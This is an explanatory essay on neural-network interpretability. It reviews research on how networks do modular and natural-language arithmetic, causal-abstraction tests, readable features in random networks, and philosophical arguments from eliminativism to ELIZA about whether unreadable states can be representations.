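Other networks add in a different way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59. One with ordinary attention used the clock algorithm. Another, with attention fixed to treat the two numbers alike, used a method they named the pizza algorithm.

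The pizza algorithm also places the two numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them. On an ordinary clock, 1 + 2 and 10 + 5 both give 3. The midpoint of 1 and 2 is near the edge, at 45 degrees, and the midpoint of 10 and 5 is near the centre, at 225 degrees. Both are on the same line through the centre, as is the midpoint of every other pair that adds up to 3. The network can therefore find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on, or which pair of opposite pizza slices contains it.

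The clock algorithm has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other, which attention makes possible. The pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ordinary neurons can easily calculate.

The pizza algorithm works poorly when the two numbers being added are opposite or nearly opposite each other on the circle. On a clock, 1 and 7 are opposite, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre even though their sums are 8 and 10. With 59 positions, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. The network makes up for this by using several circles. It was right 32.8 per cent of the time with only one circle left in place, 91.4 per cent with three, and 100 per cent with six.

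This weakness also helped Zhong and colleagues tell the algorithms apart. A pizza network should be more confident when its two input numbers are close together on the circle, whereas a clock network's confidence should not depend on the distance. They scored each network from 0 to 1, where 1 means distance makes no difference. The fixed-attention network scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85. The pizza formula also accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the fixed-attention network's output scores, compared with about 75 per cent for the clock formula. Both networks use tidy algorithms to choose the same answers, but the algorithms are different.

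Most of the networks in the study were neither clear clocks nor clear pizzas. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks that got every validation question right arranged the numbers in circles, and the share was between 6 and 12 per cent for networks with two to four layers. The test for circles was strict, so some of the others may have been nearly circular, but some placed the numbers along a line or a complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left them for later study. These networks generalised perfectly, although nobody had explained how. If all the unexplained networks were messy, a messy network could still do this task well, whereas failing to recognise a mechanism would be weak evidence of messiness if they turned out to be tidy.

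Whether networks trained on modular addition use different algorithms depends partly on how detailed the description is. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for a single abstract algorithm behind the known variants. Among these variants, networks without attention learned every possible frequency, while one-layer transformers learned far fewer.

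### Multiplication in the wrong basis

Networks can also learn to multiply modulo a prime number, but for some time their mechanism looked much less tidy than the one for addition. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), which did not attempt a full interpretation, reported that multiplication used all the frequencies about equally, whereas addition used only a few.

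*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that the apparent mess came from the way researchers had described the networks. They had arranged the numbers in the usual order, 1, 2, 3 and so on, which suits addition. A different order suits multiplication, as the powers of 3 modulo 7 show:

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3, modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

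Nonzero numbers can be multiplied modulo 7 by writing them as powers of 3 and adding the exponents, which are called discrete logarithms. The exponents of 2 and 6 are 2 and 3, which add to 5, and the number with exponent 5 is 5. Direct multiplication gives the same answer, because 2 × 6 = 12, which leaves 5 when divided by 7. The exponents start again at 0 after 5, so multiplication modulo 7 is equivalent to addition modulo 6.

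When the researchers arranged the numbers by exponent, without changing the networks, the dense pattern became sparse and the neurons fell into clear groups by frequency. The researchers could then read the algorithm.

DeMoss and colleagues had found a hint of this 18 months earlier. Their multiplication networks became more compressible as they generalised, and the compression method did not depend on choosing the right frequencies. A network that can be compressed that much probably has some simple structure, even if the usual analysis does not reveal it.

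### Two accounts of how language models add

The networks above were trained only on thousands of examples of a single kind of sum, whereas language models learn arithmetic from general text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four language models (Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) add, subtract, multiply and divide. They used only numbers that the models read as a single token, which for Llama 3 8B meant numbers up to 1,000.

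The researchers first looked for the parts of the model that matter for arithmetic, by replacing each part's activity on one problem with its activity on another and measuring how much the answer changed. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough to preserve most of the performance. They then plotted which problems activated each neuron. On 226 − 68, for example, one neuron is active because the result is between 150 and 180, and it makes all the answers in that range a little more likely. Other neurons respond to features such as the first number being even.

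Together, such rules can pick out a single answer. In an invented example, one rule might favour answers between 150 and 180, another answers ending in 8, and a third answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 satisfies all three. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to at least one rule of this general kind, and concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm or a list of memorised sums.

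To test this, they switched off all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy on the sums to which that heuristic applied fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points, more than on other sums. It did not fall to zero, partly because several heuristics support each answer. Sums that Llama 3 8B got wrong had more relevant heuristics than sums it got right, but together those heuristics gave the right answer slightly less support. The study therefore rejected a lack of relevant heuristics as the explanation for the models' mistakes.

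Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion after studying addition of numbers from 0 to 99 in two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and the newer Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-J was right 80.5 per cent of the time, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0 per cent.

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the models represent a number by its position on a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The line gives the approximate size, the circle of 10 gives the last digit, and the circle of 2 shows whether the number is even. They call this shape a helix. They propose that the models rotate the helices for the two numbers being added to form the helix for the sum, much as the clock algorithm does.

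In one test, researchers gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced the model's activity for that number with the activity the helix formula predicts for the right one. At best, this restored the model's preference for the right answer 86 per cent as much as copying in the real activity for the right number did. A polynomial with the same number of terms restored only 37 per cent as much. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no useful effect, so flexibility alone does not explain the formula's success.

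They also traced how GPT-J, which has 28 layers, adds two numbers. Attention in layers 9 to 14 mostly brings the two numbers together, neurons in layers 14 to 18 form the helix for the sum, and neurons in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into an answer.

These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 8 is called a heuristic in one account, while the other describes its activity as a wave that repeats every 10 numbers. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activity of the most important neurons with combinations of such waves, the model kept about 75 per cent of the performance those neurons contributed. The last stage could well look like a bag of heuristics, since many neurons have to turn a position on several circles into one answer.

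The accounts differ over what happens before that. If Nikankin and colleagues are right that the answer comes mostly from independent rules, no single intermediate result should be essential. If the clock account is right, changing the helix for the sum in the middle layers should shift all the later rules together towards the new sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark have part of the evidence for the clock account, because activity predicted from the helix for the sum could restore the right answer. But they could not find the step that multiplies the sines and cosines, and they accept that the models may combine the clock with other methods. The helix for the sum also mattered less in Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models.

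Sun also looked for a shared procedure, by comparing the circuits that Google's small model gemma-2-2b uses to add numbers of different lengths. Each number had one to eight digits, which gives 64 combinations of lengths. Sun ranked the model's connections by importance for each combination, then grouped the combinations with similar rankings. At one similarity threshold, there were about five groups, and sums with a longer first number were in a different group from sums with a longer second number. Swapping the lengths also changed accuracy, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points, even though the order of two numbers doesn't affect their sum. At a looser threshold, all 64 combinations formed a single group. The model seems to use a common core with different extra parts for different cases, so it may not fit neatly into either category, one algorithm or many.

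All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and their mistakes are not a guide to what current models can do.

### The same skull from two networks

In all the comparisons so far, the networks might have differed slightly in what they computed. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that produce the same image, so only their internal workings differ.

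Each network draws one picture. It receives a pixel's position and returns that pixel's colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. Kumar and colleagues can also draw each neuron's activity as a picture. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked, and one line of choices led to a skull. The researchers trained a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull in the usual way.

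The two networks produce identical-looking skulls, but their neurons' pictures differ. In the bred network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the neurons' pictures are irregular patchworks, and left–right symmetry appears only in the final output.

The difference affects how the image changes when a single weight is changed. In the bred network, changing one weight might open the skull's mouth or close one eye, but the image was still a skull. In the trained network, such changes distorted the image in ways that made no sense. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts do the same job, and entangled because changing one thing also changes others that should be independent.

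Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the trained network would look tidy in another basis. They tried one alternative basis and also changed the weights in random directions, which does not depend on any choice of basis. Again, only the bred network produced meaningful variations. This is fairly good evidence that the trained network's disorder does not come from the choice of basis. Two other images gave similar results.

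However, the study did not measure generalisation. Training covered every pixel, which left no new inputs to test the network on. The network could also get each side right separately, so training did not require it to learn the symmetry. The experiment shows that a network can score perfectly without being well organised, and that the bred network is easier to modify. The claim that fractured representations make large models worse at generalising, creating or learning new things is a conjecture, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge.

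Kumar and colleagues' evidence from large models consists of inconsistent answers. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, while GPT-4 could do both. They point out that GPT-4 might have learned a single method of counting or might only have learned to handle more cases, and its answers alone are not enough to tell which.

The comparison also doesn't identify what caused the difference. The Picbreeder networks started small and grew, people chose which ones survived, and nobody was aiming for a skull from the start. In earlier work that Kumar and colleagues cite, networks evolved by the same method towards a fixed target image were larger than the originals. This suggests that a fixed target matters, though a larger network isn't necessarily fractured.

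### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Another way to test a model is to give it a new task that should be easy if it has learned the right principle. Kepler could predict the planets' orbits from their geometry, while Newton's law of gravitation explained those orbits and applied to other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model trained only to predict orbits makes the same advance.

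They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position. They then trained the model a little further to predict the force on each planet, giving it the true force at 1 per cent of the points in our own solar system. Its predictions for the remaining points were poor. A very simple method given the planets' true positions, velocities and masses did well with the same number of examples.

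A larger test used a program to search for a formula that fitted the model's force predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The program found a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the formulas did not include distance. When it searched the predictions of a method that had the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time.

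One possible objection is that the force depends on the planet's mass, and a light planet's orbit gives almost no information about its mass. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by including two known forces from each test system in the further training. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it did no better.

The five formulas are weaker evidence than they look, because a program that searches for a formula will return one even when the predictions are mostly error, and it may well return a different one each time. The results show that the model did not transfer to forces, but not that it contains five laws. Vafa and colleagues say only that it behaves as if it constructs different laws.

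They did not examine the network's internal workings either. A model can predict an orbit from the shape of an ellipse without using forces, and that method could be quite tidy. So we can't tell from the failure to find Newton's law whether the mechanism is messy or a neat solution to a different problem.

Their experiments with the board game Othello make the second possibility more plausible. Models trained to predict legal moves were poor at learning new tasks that depended on the whole board. When the researchers trained one of these models to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the incorrect board frequently had the same legal moves as the real one. The model seems to have kept the distinctions that mattered for its original task and lost others, which makes its representation limited but not obviously disorganised.

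The orbit model was small and was trained only on orbits, so results from it do not show whether current general-purpose models can use Newton's law.

### Telling a messy mechanism from an unread one

A network's tidiness is not a reliable guide to its competence. The trained skull network is messy but makes no visible mistakes, while the bracket-counting circuit that Gao and colleagues found is simple but fails on long lists. Tidiness and competence are more closely linked when a network was trained on only some of the cases, because a rule that covers every case also works on the rest. Even so, a large enough set of heuristics can handle every position in a board game. Arithmetic is harder to handle this way, as Nikankin and colleagues point out, because no single heuristic is likely to work for all possible results.

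To call a mechanism messy, researchers need evidence that it consists of many separate parts, and not merely that they have failed to find a unifying rule. Three kinds of test can provide it:

| Test | Expected with separate rules | Expected with one shared procedure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| New inputs | Success depends on which rules happen to apply | Success throughout, or errors at the procedure's known weak points | Networks with the same outputs cannot be told apart |
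| Targeted interventions | Disabling a part affects mainly its own cases | Disabling a part has the effects that the procedure predicts for all cases | Spare parts can hide the damage |
| Transfer to a related task | The network needs many new examples | A few examples are enough | The network may have a tidy procedure for something else |

The intervention test requires a definite prediction. A pizza network left with one circle fails on about two-thirds of pairs. The pizza algorithm predicts failure on pairs that are nearly opposite on the remaining circle, and the network did fail at those distances. Without that prediction, the failures could look like the loss of many separate rules. Nikankin and colleagues' evidence for separate heuristics is useful for the same reason, because they predicted which sums each group of neurons would affect.

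None of these tests rules out a simpler description that nobody has tried, as the multiplication networks show. Compression can still reveal that a network has become simpler before anyone knows how to interpret it. But a network that does not compress might have structure that a better compression method would find.

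## Whether unreadable states can be representations

Failing to read a network's mechanism doesn't show that there is nothing in it to read. The most careful argument from unreadability to something like that conclusion is decades older than today's large language models. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that if human memory works like a certain kind of neural network, people have no beliefs.

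### The case against beliefs

A better theory sometimes eliminates the things an older theory described and sometimes only corrects what was believed about them. Chemists once explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, and stopped believing in it when they had a better theory in which nothing corresponded to it. Copernicus replaced Ptolemy's badly mistaken theory of the planets without concluding that planets don't exist. Ramsey and colleagues therefore asked whether anything in a network could be what people ordinarily call a belief.

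Their first premise is that common sense treats beliefs as separate, meaningful states that cause other beliefs and behaviour. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. In another example, Inspector Clouseau holds two beliefs, that the hotel in the village has shut for the season and that no train is running in the morning. When the butler claims to have spent the evening at the hotel and returned on the train, either belief would be enough to show that the butler is lying. Common sense assumes that there is a fact about which belief led Clouseau to that conclusion.

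The second premise is that some networks have no such states. These networks spread each piece of information over many weights, and the hidden neurons between input and output have no natural interpretation. If such networks correctly describe human memory itself, and not merely the hardware beneath it, then nothing in our heads is a belief. Ramsey and colleagues did not say whether such networks correctly describe human memory.

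To illustrate the second premise, they trained a network with 16 inputs, four hidden neurons and one output to classify 16 statements, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs", as true or false. Eight binary digits encoded the animal and eight the attribute. The network learned all 16 statements and also accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", neither of which it had been trained on. A second network learned the same 16 statements plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from the first network's in many places, and no part of the second network corresponded to the added statement. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because two networks trained on identical statements but starting from different random weights would usually differ throughout as well.

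The digits also allow a much simpler rule. For cats and dogs, a statement is true exactly when the attribute's code contains at least four 1s, and for fish exactly when it contains fewer. This rule gets all 17 statements right, along with the two new ones about cats. Two hidden neurons could implement it, one active for true statements about cats and dogs and the other for true statements about fish. Ramsey and colleagues do not discuss this rule, and their network may not have learned it. But a network that had learned it would be easy to read and would still have no separate state for "Dogs have fur". Their argument therefore depends on the lack of separate states rather than on opacity.

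Ramsey and colleagues accept that both networks "store or represent the information that dogs have fur", but they deny that this information takes the form of a belief.

### Replies

Ramsey and colleagues added that the many possible networks that accept "Dogs have fur" have nothing in common that a theory of networks could state. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky rejected this part of the second premise. He argued that such networks do share properties, which a more mathematical description of their weights can reveal. In a network with no hidden neurons, for example, the answer depends on whether a weighted sum of the statement's digits passes the threshold. All such networks that accept "Dogs have fur" have weights that take the sum for that statement past the threshold, however much they differ otherwise. A critic could object that this condition does little more than restate the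 network's answer.

In *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, Forster and Saidel (1994) also rejected the second premise. They took Ramsey and colleagues to assume that when the neurons and connections encoding one representation are active, everything else they encode must be active too. They built a network as a counterexample.

A smaller, invented example shows how this is possible. A network with two inputs stores the price of tea, 3, and the price of coffee, 1. The input for tea is (1, 1), the input for coffee is (1, −1), and the output is half the weighted sum. Weights of 4 and 2 give the right prices, because (4 + 2)/2 = 3 and (4 − 2)/2 = 1. Raising the price of coffee to 5 while keeping tea at 3 requires changing both weights, to 8 and −2. The output for tea stays the same because the two changes cancel when the weights are added. Neither weight stands for either price,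 yet the stored price of coffee can change without affecting the output for tea.

Someone who accepts the 1990 argument could say that these prices are not truly distributed, since a change of basis separates them. But if "distributed" means that no description separates the contents, then finding a network's weights hard to read is not enough to show that it is distributed. Haybron (2000) makes a related point in *The causal and explanatory role of information stored in connectionist networks*, that any difficulty in saying which stored information caused an output comes from storing many items in the same weights, not from spreading one item over many weights.

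In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich describes a reply by the philosopher Andy Clark that rejects both premises. Clark accepts that individual beliefs cause actions, but not that they have to be separate inner states. To find out whether a belief caused an action, we can ask whether the person would have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 would not have dialled without believing there had been a crash, but would have dialled without believing that cats have fur. In *Beyond Eliminativism*, Clark argues more generally that a good high-level description can group together physically different mechanisms.

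Stich objects that Clark's test gives the wrong answer about Clouseau. If Clouseau reasoned from his belief about the train but would otherwise have thought of the hotel, removing the belief about the train would not have changed his conclusion, even though that belief caused it. This is a good objection to the test as stated. Researchers who disable part of a network have the same problem when another part takes over its function, and they can partly solve it by recording which parts were active on the original run.

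Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, identifies a more damaging missing step. Even if a network has no separate part for each proposition, its representations of propositions may still have effects, because a state spread over many parts can have effects too. Egan compares beliefs to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which has a distinct role in molecular genetics, although its complicated chemical structure may have no distinct role in biochemistry. Similarly, beliefs could be separate in psychology without being separate in a theory of networks.

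Stich, one of the argument's originators, later doubted its last step as well. If common sense is wrong about how beliefs work, beliefs may not exist, or they may exist but work differently from how people think. He found no theory of reference that settles which, and concluded that the claim that beliefs don't exist is probably neither true nor false.

### What separable features change

Ramsey and colleagues conceded that networks like theirs might encode propositions separately in a way nobody had noticed, and that finding such an encoding would seriously undermine their argument. They thought their critics had to show that such an encoding was likely.

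The critics now have more evidence, because researchers have found neurons and directions in trained networks that stand for particular things and that they can alter with predictable effects. The lack of an obvious interpretation for a hidden neuron is therefore much weaker evidence that the neuron has no interpretation than it seemed in 1990.

But separable features are not enough for separable beliefs, because a network can have a feature for dogs and a feature for fur without having the belief that dogs have fur. Beliefs also last when nobody is using them. Ramsey and colleagues point out that most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, while a pattern of activation exists only while the network is processing the relevant input. They consider the suggestion that a belief is a network's lasting disposition to produce a certain pattern, but reply that in networks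 like theirs nobody can separate one such disposition from another.

A better candidate would be a part of the weights that holds one fact and can be removed without disturbing the others. The parameter-decomposition methods described earlier are designed to find such parts, but the ones found so far do not yet amount to a list of beliefs. The second premise may still be true of some networks, but researchers would have to establish it by trying to separate the contents, not by noting that the weights look jumbled.

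### What a state must do to represent something

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a test from animal psychology to explain what representation involves. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the relation in the first pair, same or different, also holds in the second. The correct answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs (two diamonds and two smiling faces) or differ in both (a diamond with a square and a smiling face with a frowning one). It is no if they match in only one pair (two diamonds, and a smiling face with a frowning one).

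One algorithm for the task has three steps. It works out whether the first pair matches, works out whether the second pair matches, and compares the two results. Suppose a network has an internal state R that seems to record whether the two faces match. Harding's conditions for R to represent this are:

- *Information*: R carries information about whether the faces match.
- *Use*: the network uses that information to do the task.
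- *Misrepresentation*: R can be wrong, for example by being in its "match" state when the faces differ.

The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein have proposed four standards for belief-like states in language models. The state should be accurate on subjects the model can be expected to have learned about. It should be coherent, so that the model does not treat a statement and its negation as both true. It should work the same way across subjects, and the model should use it in producing its outputs.

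None of these conditions depends on a human reader. A state can carry information, guide a network's answer and sometimes be wrong without anyone knowing that it exists. Researchers have to find a state to show that it meets the conditions, but it can meet them before it is found. In the earlier example, replacing a layer's numbers with random mixtures of them makes the states harder to read without changing what the next layer can recover.

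Of the conditions for being a representation, misrepresentation is the one most likely to depend on an interpreter. Suppose a network wrongly treats one pair of different faces as matching. We could say that R misrepresents those faces, or that it accurately represents a slightly odder property, "matching, or being this particular pair". Geiger and colleagues accept that the odder description fits the network better. To call the case a mistake, we need a reason to prefer the simpler description, and they suggest two. The system might treat its answer as an error and learn from it, or the simpler description might better predict what the network does next. The first reason depends only on the system, while the second depends partly on what people want to predict. Neither requires anyone to be able to read R unaided.

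### How to test a network against an algorithm

Causal abstraction tests whether a network implements an algorithm by changing corresponding parts of both and comparing the results. In a small network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, two hidden neurons handle the first pair of inputs, x₁ and x₂, with activations relu(x₁ − x₂) and relu(x₂ − x₁). Both neurons are at 0 if the inputs match, and one is at 1 if they differ, so together they correspond to the algorithm's first step, which checks whether the first pair matches.

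To run the test, we first give the network the inputs 1, 1 and 1, 0. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is no. We then run the network on an input whose first pair is 1, 0, copy the activations of those two neurons, and paste them into the original run. This is like changing the algorithm's first result from "match" to "differ". Both pairs now count as different, so the algorithm's answer changes to yes. If the network's answer changes too, it has passed one test. A network that implements the algorithm exactly would pass every such test.

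Geiger and other colleagues trained networks on this task and found no groups of neurons that matched the steps of the algorithm. They did find a match when they rotated the axes they used to describe a hidden layer. An interpreter who considered only groups of neurons would have wrongly concluded that the networks did not use the algorithm.

Allowing more ways to redescribe a network makes it easier to find a mechanism, whether or not the network has it. The tests below concern the risk of finding a mechanism that isn't there, which affects people who take an easy interpretation as proof of a real representation.

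### Readable features in random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature, then used it to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage had activated that feature.

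In many settings, features from random models scored about as well as those from trained models. The difference was clearer in the smallest models. Bricken and colleagues had also found that such scores distinguished trained from random weights in their one-layer model. In the largest model, the curves for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell almost to chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so the model's input had no consistent relation to the text.

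The most likely explanation is that much of the order comes from the text. Many features are active on only one or a few tokens. A feature that is active whenever the word "river" appears is very easy to explain, and a random network may pass on enough information about its input for an autoencoder to find such a feature. Heap and colleagues used small artificial examples to show that random networks could preserve this kind of order in their inputs or even add to it, but they did not establish which happens in the transformers.

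In Harding's terms, a feature of this kind carries information about the text. But a random model predicts text very badly, so it has no successful performance for the feature to contribute to. A good explanation of what activates a feature is therefore evidence that the feature carries information, but not that the model uses it.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores did not reflect. They measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. In trained models, features in later layers were less tied to particular tokens, as we would expect if the model were forming more abstract concepts. In random models, features stayed specific to a few tokens at every depth. The similar scores therefore show that a high average score would be about as likely if the model had learned nothing, but not that autoencoders find nothing real in trained models.

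### Several circuits for one behaviour

Trained networks give reason for caution too, as well as those with random weights. Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions, using networks small enough to check every possible explanation of a given kind. They found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, several interpretations of a single circuit, and several algorithms that passed causal tests on the same network.

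Some of these explanations may be compatible. The toy network in the section on complexity theory contained two circuits that computed the same function. So finding one circuit and reading an algorithm off it does not show that the network works only that way. An easy interpretation is stronger evidence when researchers have also looked for rival interpretations and found that they fail.

In larger networks, the circuit that researchers find can also depend on which examples they use. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Certified Circuits* that replacing a few examples with others that have the same meaning can change the circuit substantially. For example, if researchers use photographs taken on land to find a circuit for recognising crocodiles, that circuit may fail on crocodiles in water.

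Their remedy is to run the same search many times, each time on a random part of the examples, and count how often it includes each component. Components that almost always appear go into the circuit, those that almost never appear stay out, and the method makes no decision about the rest. If it deletes each example with probability p and requires agreement above a level t, then with high confidence its decisions hold for any r additions, deletions or replacements, where

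r = log(1.5 − t) / log p, rounded down.

With p = 0.9 and t = 0.95, r is 5. In one case, the method kept a neuron for teeth in the circuit for African crocodiles and left out an unstable neuron for birds. Across the study, the stable circuits had up to 80 per cent fewer components than ordinary ones and up to 56 per cent higher accuracy.

The guarantee makes a circuit less likely to reflect a quirk of the examples, but a different search method could still produce another circuit that is just as stable.

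### A mapping for every algorithm

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that under simple definitions of "implementing a computation", almost any physical system counts as carrying out almost any computation. Many philosophers thought requiring the system to respond correctly to interventions would solve the problem.

Denis Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that it doesn't if people may redescribe the network in any way they like. Their theorem says that for any algorithm and any suitable network, there is a mapping under which the network implements the algorithm and passes every intervention test. As Geiger and colleagues summarise them, the assumptions are roughly that:

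- the network gives the right outputs for the task
- it is large enough for the algorithm to fit inside it
- different states of one layer lead to different states of the next, so no information is lost on the way.

If a network loses no information about its input, each hidden state it reaches in normal use comes from exactly one input. Someone can therefore define a mapping that recovers the input from a hidden state, runs any chosen algorithm on that input, and labels the state with the algorithm's intermediate results. To imitate a change to one of those results, the mapping selects another hidden state that leads to the required output. The network only has to preserve the input and produce the right output, because the mapping computes the intermediate results.

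Geiger and colleagues give a milder example, an imaginary system that does the task with two pairs using two internal variables. The first records whether the first pair matches, but nothing reads it. The second works out the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the system copies it to the output. Neither variable records whether the second pair matches, but together they determine it, because the second pair matches exactly when the two variables are equal. Under a mapping that uses this fact, and with rather complicated interventions, the system counts as implementing the three-step algorithm, though most people would say that it does something else.

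According to Geiger and colleagues, Sutter and colleagues found some of the mappings strikingly difficult to learn, even though they used powerful reversible networks and the theorem guaranteed that the mappings exist. In another experiment, however, Sutter and colleagues started from language models with random weights, which could not work out who receives something in sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". The learned mappings still matched these models to an algorithm for the task with a perfect score. Mappings that powerful would have fitted the algorithm whether or not the models had learned it.

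Researchers had encountered a simpler version of the problem with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict some property from a model's activations. Davies and Khakzar note that a flexible enough probe with enough training data can memorise any such task, regardless of the model. The probe's success may therefore be due to what the probe learned rather than what the model represents.

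### Choosing among the mappings

One response is that a network does implement every algorithm that some mapping can match to it. Geiger and colleagues accept this as a minimal definition, because even a strange mapping shows in principle how to control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they say that not every such match is an explanation. People usually want to predict what a system will do on new inputs or after more training, and most mappings are useless for that.

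They give the example of a child who can do the task with shapes and faces. If the child uses the three-step algorithm and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we would expect the child to manage pairs of arrows too. The state that recorded whether two faces matched would now record whether two arrows did. If the child fails, that state represented at most a narrower kind of sameness. A contrived mapping fitted to the original shapes and faces gives no reason to expect any particular result with arrows.

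Work by Jing Huang and colleagues (2025) gives this some experimental support. They allowed only linear mappings, such as rotations, and found that the variables they located helped predict how models would do on variants of a task where other methods of prediction could fail. One task is to determine whether a price lies between two others. The variant gives the prices in Turkish lira or Canadian dollars, which should make no difference to a model that uses the right algorithm.

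Tying the choice of mapping to generalisation is a good answer to the theorem, provided that the test is whether the interpretation predicts the network's behaviour, not whether the network succeeds. A network that looks up stored answers also has an algorithm. The correct interpretation of it predicts failure on new inputs, and that failure should count as evidence for the interpretation. On this answer, an interpretation can also lose support later, since a mapping that has predicted everything so far may fail on a new kind of input.

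Researchers who allow only linear mappings may miss real representations that are not linear. Róbert Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position as a size, so the same symbol could be many times larger in one position than in another. Geiger and colleagues call these "onion" representations patently non-linear. They knew of no one who had shown that a pretrained large language model stores a variable this way, but researchers who allow only linear mappings would be unlikely to find one.

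Researchers can therefore find the right limit by testing a method on networks whose workings they know. Suppose, using invented numbers, that unrestricted mappings fit an algorithm to 99 per cent of networks that use it and 99 per cent of networks that don't. Neither a successful fit nor a failed one would help determine whether a new network uses the algorithm. Now suppose linear mappings fit 70 per cent of the first kind and 5 per cent of the second. Starting from even odds, a successful fit raises the probability that the network uses the algorithm to about 0.93, and a failed one lowers it to 0.24. Restricting the mapping makes both results informative, including the failure that people describe as opacity.

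Random networks are useful controls for testing an interpretability method, because a method that succeeds on them cannot be relying on anything the network has learned. But a method might easily tell trained networks from random ones and still confuse two trained networks that use different algorithms, such as the clock and pizza networks for modular addition. Researchers who want to know which algorithm a network uses also need controls that use the rival algorithm.

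Interventions then test whether the network uses the information in a state or merely carries it. They are most convincing on inputs that weren't used to choose the mapping. If researchers choose a simple mapping using some inputs, and changing the state it picks out has the predicted effects on others, that is good evidence of a representation, even if no single neuron can be interpreted on its own. If the same search repeatedly finds such states in comparable networks known to have them but finds none in this network, that is some evidence that the state is absent.

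## Whether explaining a mechanism counts against understanding

Suppose researchers find a representation in a network, show that the network uses it, and explain the rest of the mechanism. Some people would conclude that the network never understood anything, because its work turned out to be ordinary calculation. This reasoning is much older than today's networks.

### ELIZA

In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist in typed conversations. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, wrote that once somebody explains such a program in plain language, its "magic crumbles away" and it looks like a mere collection of procedures. The observer thinks "I could have written that" and stops calling the program intelligent. Weizenbaum published his explanation partly to have this effect.

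ELIZA looks for a keyword, matches the sentence against a template and puts some of the pieces into a stock reply. One template splits "It seems that you hate me" into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". A rule then drops the first piece, swaps the pronouns and produces "What makes you think I hate you". Another rule in Weizenbaum's explanation turns "I am" followed by any words into "How long have you been" followed by the same words. This rule would work as well on "I am a triangle with four sides" as on "I am very unhappy these days".

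Weizenbaum chose psychotherapy because a therapist can answer a remark about a boat ride with "Tell me about boats" without seeming ignorant. The person typing assumes the reply has a purpose, and so supplies much of the apparent understanding.

As a general argument against understanding in machines, the remark might run as follows:

1. A program seems to understand because it behaves impressively and people don't know how.
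2. An explanation shows that the program consists of simple procedures.
3. None of these procedures understands anything.
4. If no part of a system understands anything, neither does the whole.
5. The program therefore understands nothing.

The fourth premise is the weak one. No single transistor in the MOS 6502 can run Donkey Kong, but the chip can. Presumably no single neuron understands English either. Anyone who applies the premise to programs but not to brains has to explain the relevant difference.

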